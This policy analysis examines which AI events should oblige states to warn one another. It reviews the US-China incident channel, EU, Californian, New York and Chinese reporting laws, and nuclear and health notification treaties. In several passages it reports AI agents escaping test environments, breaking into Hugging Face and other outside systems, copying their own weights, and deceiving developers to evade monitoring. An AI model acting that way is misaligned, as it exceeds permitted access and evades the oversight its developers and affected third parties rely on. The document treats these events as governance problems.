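# Defining an international AI emergency: which events should oblige a state to warn others

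## What is an international AI emergency, and what does notifying one involve?

An international AI emergency is an event involving artificial intelligence, under way or about to happen, that is so serious that other states need to know of it at once to protect themselves or help contain it. Notifying one means warning another government or an international body about it. States have long owed each other such warnings about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. They have only begun to accept that they should give them for AI, and they have not yet agreed which events count. The most prominent attempt to arrange such warnings is a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

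### The channel between the United States and China

U.S. and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China, the two governments agreed to restart talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

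On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents grave enough to be national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent presented this as a line of communication, well short of a treaty. The Chinese side confirmed that the two sides had discussed AI but gave no public answer to the proposal.

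Press accounts of that day contain two different thresholds. In Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), the proposed "notification mechanism" covers incidents that *could affect* national security, which is much the wider of the two. For example, an AI system probing a power company's network could affect national security from the first minute but may never become a national security event. A government would give notice early under the wider wording, but might wait until the power failed under the narrower one.

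The announcement used neither wording. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the next day the Chinese government confirmed one for "AI incidents"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list of eight outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers the channel in one sentence.

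The difference in labels could cause trouble later because researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more able than any human. A government that wanted to stay silent about the failure of a lesser system could argue that no SI incident had taken place. Probably nobody in Washington intends this, since the administration uses the term for the whole technology. The larger omission is a description of the events that would require notice. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it just as unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, who warned that dialogue must not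 "drift toward global governance". An administration that holds this view is unlikely to offer a binding list of such events soon.

According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he has also spoken of swift notice when a serious incident involves a government's own models. This wording suggests that the state whose companies built the model should give the warning, but "serious" doesn't specify how bad the incident must be. EconoTimes noted that, on the eve of the next summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents were reportable or what should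 happen after an alert.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and nothing that officials have said publicly about the meeting appears to fill these gaps. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. That understanding limits how states use AI but does not oblige them to tell anyone when a system fails, and his reported remarks do not mention the incident channel. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News'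 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so it is unclear whether they would use the military line or the incident channel to report an accident with a military AI system.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from analysts outside government, recommends a narrow, voluntary channel for dangers that both countries share: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, theft by third parties, unintended effects across borders, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Clearly hostile acts that investigators have traced to a state would go through other channels. But in the first hours of a cyberattack, nobody may know who is behind it, and a government that waits to find out whether the event is in scope will warn too late. The exclusion therefore makes more sense as a guide to what the two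 sides discuss afterwards than as a condition for the first call.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose starting with regular meetings, modeled on the agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They want the dialogue running before a crisis. Regular meetings would also give officials a calm setting in which to agree on terms.

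### Hazard, near miss, incident, emergency, crisis

The terms need defining. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the consultant Paul Triolo, speaking before the talks, expected the US and China to try to settle very basic terms, such as what a frontier AI model is. In common usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever has them can run a copy. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

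The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions in 2024 that are a common starting point for defining the events themselves. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or similar legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Both incidents and hazards can be classed as "serious". The most severe category is the AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope using only its own resources.

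Suppose a company is testing an agent that is good at breaking into computers, and someone mistakenly leaves the test machine connected to the internet. The open connection is a hazard. If the agent tries to get out and a monitor cuts it off, the company has had a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, through intervention or luck. The OECD's definition of "hazard" covers both the connection and the attempt. A warning system needs to distinguish them, because only the attempt is evidence that the agent will use an opening when it has one. If the agent gets into a hospital's network and disables its patient records, that is an incident. It becomes an emergency if the agent is still spreading to hospitals in other countries and the company cannot stop it.

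"Crisis" is the loosest of these words. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, uses it for damaging and highly visible failures that could make governments accept coordination they had refused before. Its examples include financial markets that freeze after a chain of AI failures and autonomous weapons that cross agreed limits. Whether a failure becomes a crisis in this sense is partly political, because it depends on who notices. States cannot wait for a crisis before warning others, because a warning is most useful while the event is still little known and may prevent the crisis.

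The OECD grades events by harm, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider their political effect. Neither approach measures whether another state could do anything useful with the news, which matters most for notification. The harm an event causes is often a poor guide to this. If a driverless bus crashes and kills twenty people, the incident is serious, but foreign governments can learn about it from the press. They may need to hear the same day about a near miss in which a frontier model defeats a safeguard that every other developer relies on, even though no one was hurt.

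Even the less severe categories can be hard to apply to real events. In June 2026 an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been exposed, according to EconoTimes. Whether this was an incident or a near miss depends on whether the intrusion is itself a harm. An Australian security official would probably say that it is. A treaty drafter who counted only deaths, injuries and money lost would have to say that it is not, and would need some other ground for a warning.

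### When an emergency is international

The plainest reason to involve other states is that the effects of an AI emergency cross borders. Many countries depend on the same few AI providers, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if several of these failed at once, dependent systems could collapse worldwide, from banking to food distribution. They also expect failures to spread from one field to another, as when a cyberattack sets off a market panic. A fault abroad can shut down hospitals and banks in a state that had no part in causing it. Early notice gives that state time to switch to backups.

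An AI event can also affect another state through what that state believes has happened. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes AI agents that escape a laboratory's lax safety measures and hack into a rival's critical infrastructure, or into the military networks that some states use for both conventional and nuclear forces. She points out that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks of strategic consequence. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria for giving notice, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. The most valuable information a warning can give in such a case is that nobody intended the event. The state that gives the warning benefits at least as much as the state that receives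 it. But the receiving government still has to believe the warning, and a hostile state could send the same message as cover for an attack.

Containing an AI incident can require help from other states before any harm has crossed a border. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights to servers abroad, or an AI agent rents computing power there, the developer's government has no authority to seize the servers involved. The host country's government can act, but only if someone tells it, and its help is most useful before the damage starts. A duty to notify that applied only after a minimum number of deaths would come too late in these cases.

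The last ground for notification is a danger that other states face independently. Suppose a developer discovers a simple way to make its model give detailed help with a biological weapon, and suspects that the method works on foreign models too. Developers elsewhere are exposed until they fix the flaw, even though no effect has crossed a border and there is nothing abroad to contain. This ground is the hardest to limit, because almost any weakness in a widely used technique is a shared danger to some degree. The severity threshold therefore has to exclude more cases than it does when an agent is already loose on foreign servers. The warning is also risky, because a precise description of the flaw would show others how to exploit it.

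### From detection to warning

The usual precedent for an AI channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States set up after a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union. It exchanges arms-control messages with its Russian counterpart around the clock. Al-Sayed, who writes for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sees merit in the model but also one large limitation. The center's messages concern governments' own actions, so the sender already has the information and understands it. But frontier AI research takes place in private companies, which hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson and colleagues also stress.

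An AI warning usually begins when an engineer or an automated monitor at the developer detects odd behaviour. Someone there has to decide whether it is a bug or something worse. The company then decides whether to tell its government, which some laws now require and others leave voluntary. The agency that receives the report, perhaps a cybersecurity office with no diplomatic role, has to pass it to officials who can speak for the state. Those officials decide whether to tell other governments, and which ones. Each government that receives the warning then has to judge whether it is credible and decide how to respond.

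A victim may notice the intrusion before the developer does, or a cloud company may see strange activity on its machines, and then the affected state may have to call the developer's state. But in 2026 the developers' role has been decisive. Al-Sayed notes that some of the year's breaches by AI models came to light only months later, and some only because the companies reported themselves. She concludes that a channel between states is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them to account. That seems slightly too strong, since a government could still pass on what it learned from victims or its own intelligence services, but she is right about events that only the developer can see.

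Each of these people needs a threshold, because nobody can forward every anomaly, and the losses compound with each decision. Suppose there are four decisions in a row, and each person recognises a true emergency four times in five. If the errors are independent, about 41 per cent of emergencies (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) reach the foreign government. With 95 per cent reliability at each step, the share is still only about 81 per cent. Real errors are not independent, since everyone will pass on an obvious catastrophe, while an ambiguous emergency may be held up at every step. Unfortunately, early warning would help most with the ambiguous ones.

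Thresholds early in the reporting chain must be lower than later ones. A company should report more events to its government than the government reports abroad, and with less certainty, because the government can discard a weak report but cannot recover one it never received. Drafters must also set the deadlines together, because the delays add up. If a company has fifteen days to report and its government then has one day to notify other states, a foreign state may not hear of a spreading attack until the sixteenth day, even though everyone met their obligations.

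Companies and foreign ministries also measure an incident differently. A company counts affected customers and hours of downtime, while a foreign ministry wants to know whether the danger is still growing and whether it could reach other countries. If the company's report omits those facts, officials will have to ask for them during the emergency. Al-Sayed thinks the short, standardised messages used by the nuclear centers could help here, because agreeing on a format could push governments to think through technical and procedural questions in advance. For example, to include a field for "type of event", both sides would first have to agree on the types.

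## Which AI events must already be reported, and to whom?

Companies must already report some AI events to public authorities in the European Union, California and China, and a New York law will add another reporting duty on 1 January 2027. These laws largely determine what a government will know when it considers warning others. They are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

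### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties that share one term, "serious incident". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive fields such as recruitment, policing and medical devices. Their providers must promptly tell national market surveillance authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

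- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms, so near misses fall outside the definition. The word "irreversible" narrows it further. A summary by Agent Liability EU, a guide for companies that use AI, leaves the word out. But a provider reading the Act literally could argue that a three-day power cut was not irreversible, because the power came back. On that reading, the provider would have to report the power cut only if it had killed someone or done some other serious harm.

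Providers must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has failed. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, advises companies to sort each event into one of these tiers within 24 hours of detecting it. For now, doing so is mostly preparation, because a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The postponement may not formally cover the reporting duty in Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act. But that duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the rules on those systems apply.

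The other duty, in Article 55, matters more for international emergencies. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office. This office is the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

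Article 55 is less clear than Article 73 about how severe an incident must be. Article 3(49) describes failures of AI systems, meaning finished products, while Article 55 concerns the models inside them. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, it may injure no one but require an expensive clean-up, and its developer has to decide whether that is "serious harm to property".

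OpenAI seems to have set a high threshold for reporting. It told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that it had filed no report on two other episodes. In one, its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems, and in the other they had used a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI's account is right, it may have owed no report. But outside security researchers revealed the RubyGems episode, and the AI Office had no report from OpenAI to check their account against.

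The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, is more precise. It is voluntary, but most leading Western developers except Meta have signed it, according to Euronews (2026). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories agree under Commitment 9 to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. A first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the remaining harms. The five-day category is the Code's most useful addition because it covers the theft of model weights, and cases where a model copies its own weights to outside machines, even if no one has been hurt.

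### Does the EU Act cover accidents during testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, and so was the Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations the same summer. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

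Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. That definition excludes models used for research before release, so the duty to report incidents may not apply to them.

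According to a Commission official quoted anonymously in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Commission will not enforce the EU AI Act in the testing phase, but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

Scannell has the stronger case on the text of the Act alone. The exemption covers an activity, and nothing in its wording ends it when that activity goes wrong. The Act does withdraw the exemption for "testing in real-world conditions", but it defines this as a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an escape. The Commission has a better argument in its 2025 guidelines, which count everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model.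 If the escaped model was a later version of one already on sale, it might not legally count as unreleased, though this argument would fail for a model trained from scratch. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The dispute may soon get an official answer. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it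 was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of yearly sales. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A case on those grounds could punish the companies without settling whether they must report an accident in a test.

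Even a ruling for the Commission would not cover the earliest warnings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their isolated test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. An escape that has not yet harmed anyone is not a serious incident under Article 3(49), wherever it happens.

### California's critical safety incidents

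California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Its reporting duty applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Summaries of its triggers differ, so the exact wording matters. According to the statute's text, which a public database of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

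- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

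Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone has suffered harm. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists, among the last amendments, a reduction of some categories "to those that actually result in harm". If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights and stores them, SB 53 therefore requires no report unless at least one person is later injured as a result.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade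 the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which will exclude most military uses.

The figures therefore matter for the catastrophic-risk and deception triggers, but not for weight theft or loss of control, where one injured person is enough. It is unclear whether a developer must report an autonomous cyberattack that could have killed hundreds of people but kills ten. The harm came from a catastrophic risk, because a risk of more than 50 deaths counts as catastrophic, but arguably the risk only "materialises" if the harm actually passes the figure. A developer hoping to avoid a report would choose this narrower reading, and the statute does not clearly rule it out.

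Under California's SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a developer sees its agent moving toward a hospital's network and nobody has been hurt yet, it has no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone unless the deception trigger applies.

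Unlike the EU Act, SB 53 has no general exemption for testing. Its reporting form includes a field for whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and members of the public can also file reports. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

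Congress could override these state laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). A draft from Senate negotiators would also override them, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Unless Congress enacts one of these drafts or something similar, SB 53 remains the main American rule on reporting frontier AI incidents.

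### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Judging by a summary from IRMI, an insurance publisher, a report must contain the same four items as in California: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use.

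The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Berman and Oberfield (2025), writing before the amendments in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, described the 72 hours as starting when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. On that wording, a company could investigate strange behaviour for three weeks before the 72 hours began. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For large developers, which the law defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that penalty is small compared with the damage from admitting a serious failure.

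### Chinese cybersecurity reports

China's fastest reporting duties come from cybersecurity law and apply whether or not AI was involved. The national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and bind companies that run networks in China. They cover incidents from any cause, including attacks, human error and software defects, so an AI agent's failure counts if it does enough damage to networks, data or the services that run on them. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour to the authority that oversees their sector and to the police. Most other companies must tell the provincial office of the internet regulator within four hours.

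The duty starts with incidents that the measures class as "relatively major", which include leaks of more than a million people's personal data and direct losses above 5 million yuan, or roughly $700,000. California's financial threshold is more than a thousand times higher, because its law is meant for catastrophes and the Chinese measures are meant for managing ordinary cyber incidents. If the United States and China each passed on whatever their own companies had to report, Washington would receive many reports of routine Chinese breaches and Beijing would receive almost nothing.

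China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require a provider that finds its service has produced illegal content to stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. Political speech can trigger this duty as easily as instructions for a weapon, so the duty is a poor model for an international trigger. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the areas in which officials should prepare for emergencies, but it gives developers no threshold for reporting.

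| Law and event | Harm required | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: serious incident with a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or environment | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 |
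| EU AI Act, Article 55: serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Same definition, but unclear how it applies to models | Without undue delay | AI Office | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach, including loss of weights | No injury or damage needed | 5 days | AI Office | Voluntary |
| SB 53: theft of weights, or loss of control | One death or bodily injury | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | In force |
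| SB 53: a catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | As above | As above | In force |
| SB 53: deception of the developer | None, but catastrophic risk must be materially higher | As above | As above | In force |
| RAISE Act: critical safety incident | Aligned with SB 53 | 72 hours | New York state | In force from 1 January 2027 |
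| China: "relatively major" cybersecurity incident or worse | For example, a leak of over 1 million people's data or losses above 5 million yuan | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Sector authority and police; provincial internet regulator | In force |

### Passing a report to another state

None of these laws requires a government to warn a foreign government outside its own union. The EU AI Act comes closest, because Article 73 requires a national authority that learns of a serious incident to notify the Commission immediately. Governments in the EU must therefore already warn an international body about some AI incidents. But this duty covers high-risk systems, not the frontier models most likely to cause an emergency. Companies report incidents involving those models directly to the AI Office.

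The Act allows the Commission and member states to warn countries outside the EU, but does not require them to. Article 78 preserves their existing freedom to issue warnings across borders. It also lets them share confidential information with foreign regulators with whom they have a confidentiality arrangement. The Commission could therefore tell the Japanese or US government that a model was no longer under its developer's control, but it could not hand over the developer's confidential report without such an arrangement, which officials would have to negotiate before an emergency.

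Under SB 53, California may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Foreign governments are not on the list, which is unsurprising because diplomacy is a federal matter. But sharing a report with the federal government is also optional. Before sharing any report, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The US government could therefore promise China swift notice of an incident at a Californian company without having any right under SB 53 to see the company's report.

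The 24-hour rule is slightly less restrictive about who can receive the report. It requires the developer to tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and does not limit this to American authorities. If an escaped agent were endangering patients in Germany, a developer could plausibly read the rule as permission to call the German police. California's legislators probably did not have this in mind, and the call would still be a company's report, not a warning from one country to another.

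Under China's measures, reports go up to the national internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, with no provision for telling other countries. Companies in China also have less freedom than those in California to warn other countries themselves. China's Data Security Law bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese developer would therefore need approval before sending its agent's logs to police in a country under attack.

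## What events trigger a duty to warn in nuclear and health treaties?

Two treaties oblige states to warn others of dangers that may cross borders, but they define those dangers differently. The nuclear convention describes one kind of accident in a single long sentence. The health regulations give officials a short list of diseases and four questions to answer about any other event.

### The nuclear accident convention

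The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the April 1986 Chernobyl disaster until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. The convention now has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

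Under Article 1, which Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces, an accident must meet four conditions:

- it involves something on a list: any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste plants, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioisotopes used in farming, industry, medicine and research, or radioisotopes that power spacecraft
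- radioactive material escapes, or is likely to
- the release has crossed an international border, or may do so
- the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State"

The state responsible for the facility or activity must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state that the accident physically affects or may affect.

Every condition except the list can be met by something that is only possible, so a government has to give warning before anything leaks if a leak is likely. The convention sets no numerical threshold for radioactivity, dose, distance or casualties, and it does not define "radiological safety significance". The state where the accident happens first judges whether its neighbours have reason to worry. The convention does not refer to the INES scale, which rates nuclear events from 0 to 7 and was introduced later.

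Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside Article 1. This voluntary article covers a leak that will clearly stay inside one country. It also covers an accident with a warhead, because nuclear weapons are not on Article 1's list, unless a reactor or some other listed activity is also involved. A near miss at a reactor may not count as an "accident". *Chernobyl*, a law review note on the disaster's implications for regulation, recommended amending the convention to cover nuclear incidents as well as accidents.

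It is hard to tell how often states have used the mandatory article. In 2019, the IAEA recorded 245 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities. But that figure includes events the agency learned of from earthquake alerts and the press, so it doesn't measure how many mandatory warnings states gave.

Even the Fukushima accident in Japan did not lead to a mandatory notification. On 11 March 2011 the IAEA's seismic safety centre alerted the agency's emergency staff 56 minutes after the earthquake, and they reached the Japanese authorities about 40 minutes later. Japan then supplied information, but it did so under Article 3, which is voluntary, according to a footnote in IAEA (2011). A government in Japan's position could argue that the fallout would mostly drift out to sea and matter little to the safety of any other state. The choice of article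 probably made little practical difference because the accident was already known worldwide, but it would matter more in an accident that only the operator could see.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear reactors. France's radiation safety institute estimated that 100 to 300 terabecquerels had escaped somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, according to AFP's *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). A release of that size in France would have led the authorities to protect people nearby, but the concentrations that reached the rest of Europe were harmless. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports that researchers later identified the Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals as the most likely source, although no Russian facility has reported an incident.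 Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* denies that the plant was responsible and puts the possible dose at 1/20,000 of the annual limit. An international commission investigated the release, but ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that no joint conclusion was possible.

If the ruthenium came from Mayak, Russia may still have had no duty to warn anyone. A reprocessing plant is on the list, and the material escaped and crossed borders. But the release may not have met the last condition, because such small doses may have had no safety significance *for another state*. Under this wording, an accident can endanger people near the plant and still fall below the threshold.

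### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations require almost every country to report certain health events to the World Health Organization (WHO). Until 2007 they required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Such a list is easy to apply but omits new diseases such as SARS, which spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. The revised regulations, which states adopted in 2005, cover any event that "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern". Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007) explain in *Global Public Health Security* that this much wider scope required a procedure for identifying such events. The cause can be biological, chemical, radionuclear or unknown, according to slides from WHO (2023).

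The procedure is in Annex 2, and it keeps a short list. A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype requires notification, whatever the circumstances. For any other event, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* sets out four questions in a flowchart:

- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual, or did it come unexpectedly?
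- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. If not, it must reassess the event when more information arrives. States must always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera and Ebola, but these diseases do not automatically require notification.

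Annex 2 contains no numbers either, but its two-out-of-four rule makes it broader than the nuclear convention. An event can qualify without serious harm if it is unusual and likely to spread. Harm within the state's own borders also counts. The ruthenium release would probably have been notifiable under Annex 2, even though the doses abroad were negligible, because it was unusual, spread across a continent, and may have been dangerous near its source.

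States must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. Annex 1 of the regulations gives them 48 hours for the assessment, so a warning can take three days from the first report to national officials. The 24 hours start only when the assessment is done, which allows the same kind of delay as New York's 72 hours if those run from a developer's own determination. In WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments, India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States all proposed adding the 48-hour limit to the notification article itself.

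Officials also have to judge how certain a case is when the disease is one that must always be notified. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the 24-hour period for notifying WHO of a listed disease starts when the case is confirmed. If officials strongly suspect the disease but have no laboratory result, they may discuss the case with WHO but do not have to.

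Amendments that states adopted in 2024 added a higher tier called a "pandemic emergency" (WHO, 2024). This is an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require rapid, coordinated international action. All of these conditions must hold, whereas any two positive answers under Annex 2 are enough to require notification. The new tier does not change what a state has to report. After the warning has come in, WHO's Director-General decides whether the emergency has reached the higher tier. This order makes sense because a state that had to establish all of these conditions first would warn others far too late.

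### One outbreak under Annex 2

Suppose a hospital has a cluster of severe pneumonia cases that resemble SARS, and several of its own staff have died. No laboratory has identified the cause, so the always-notify list does not yet apply. The deaths make the impact serious, and the event is unusual because healthy hospital staff rarely die of pneumonia caught at work. Those two positive answers oblige the government to notify WHO, even if it does not know whether the disease will spread abroad. If national officials heard from the hospital on Monday morning, they have until Wednesday morning to assess the event and until Thursday morning to notify WHO. If a laboratory confirms SARS in the meantime, the government must notify WHO regardless of the answers to the four questions.

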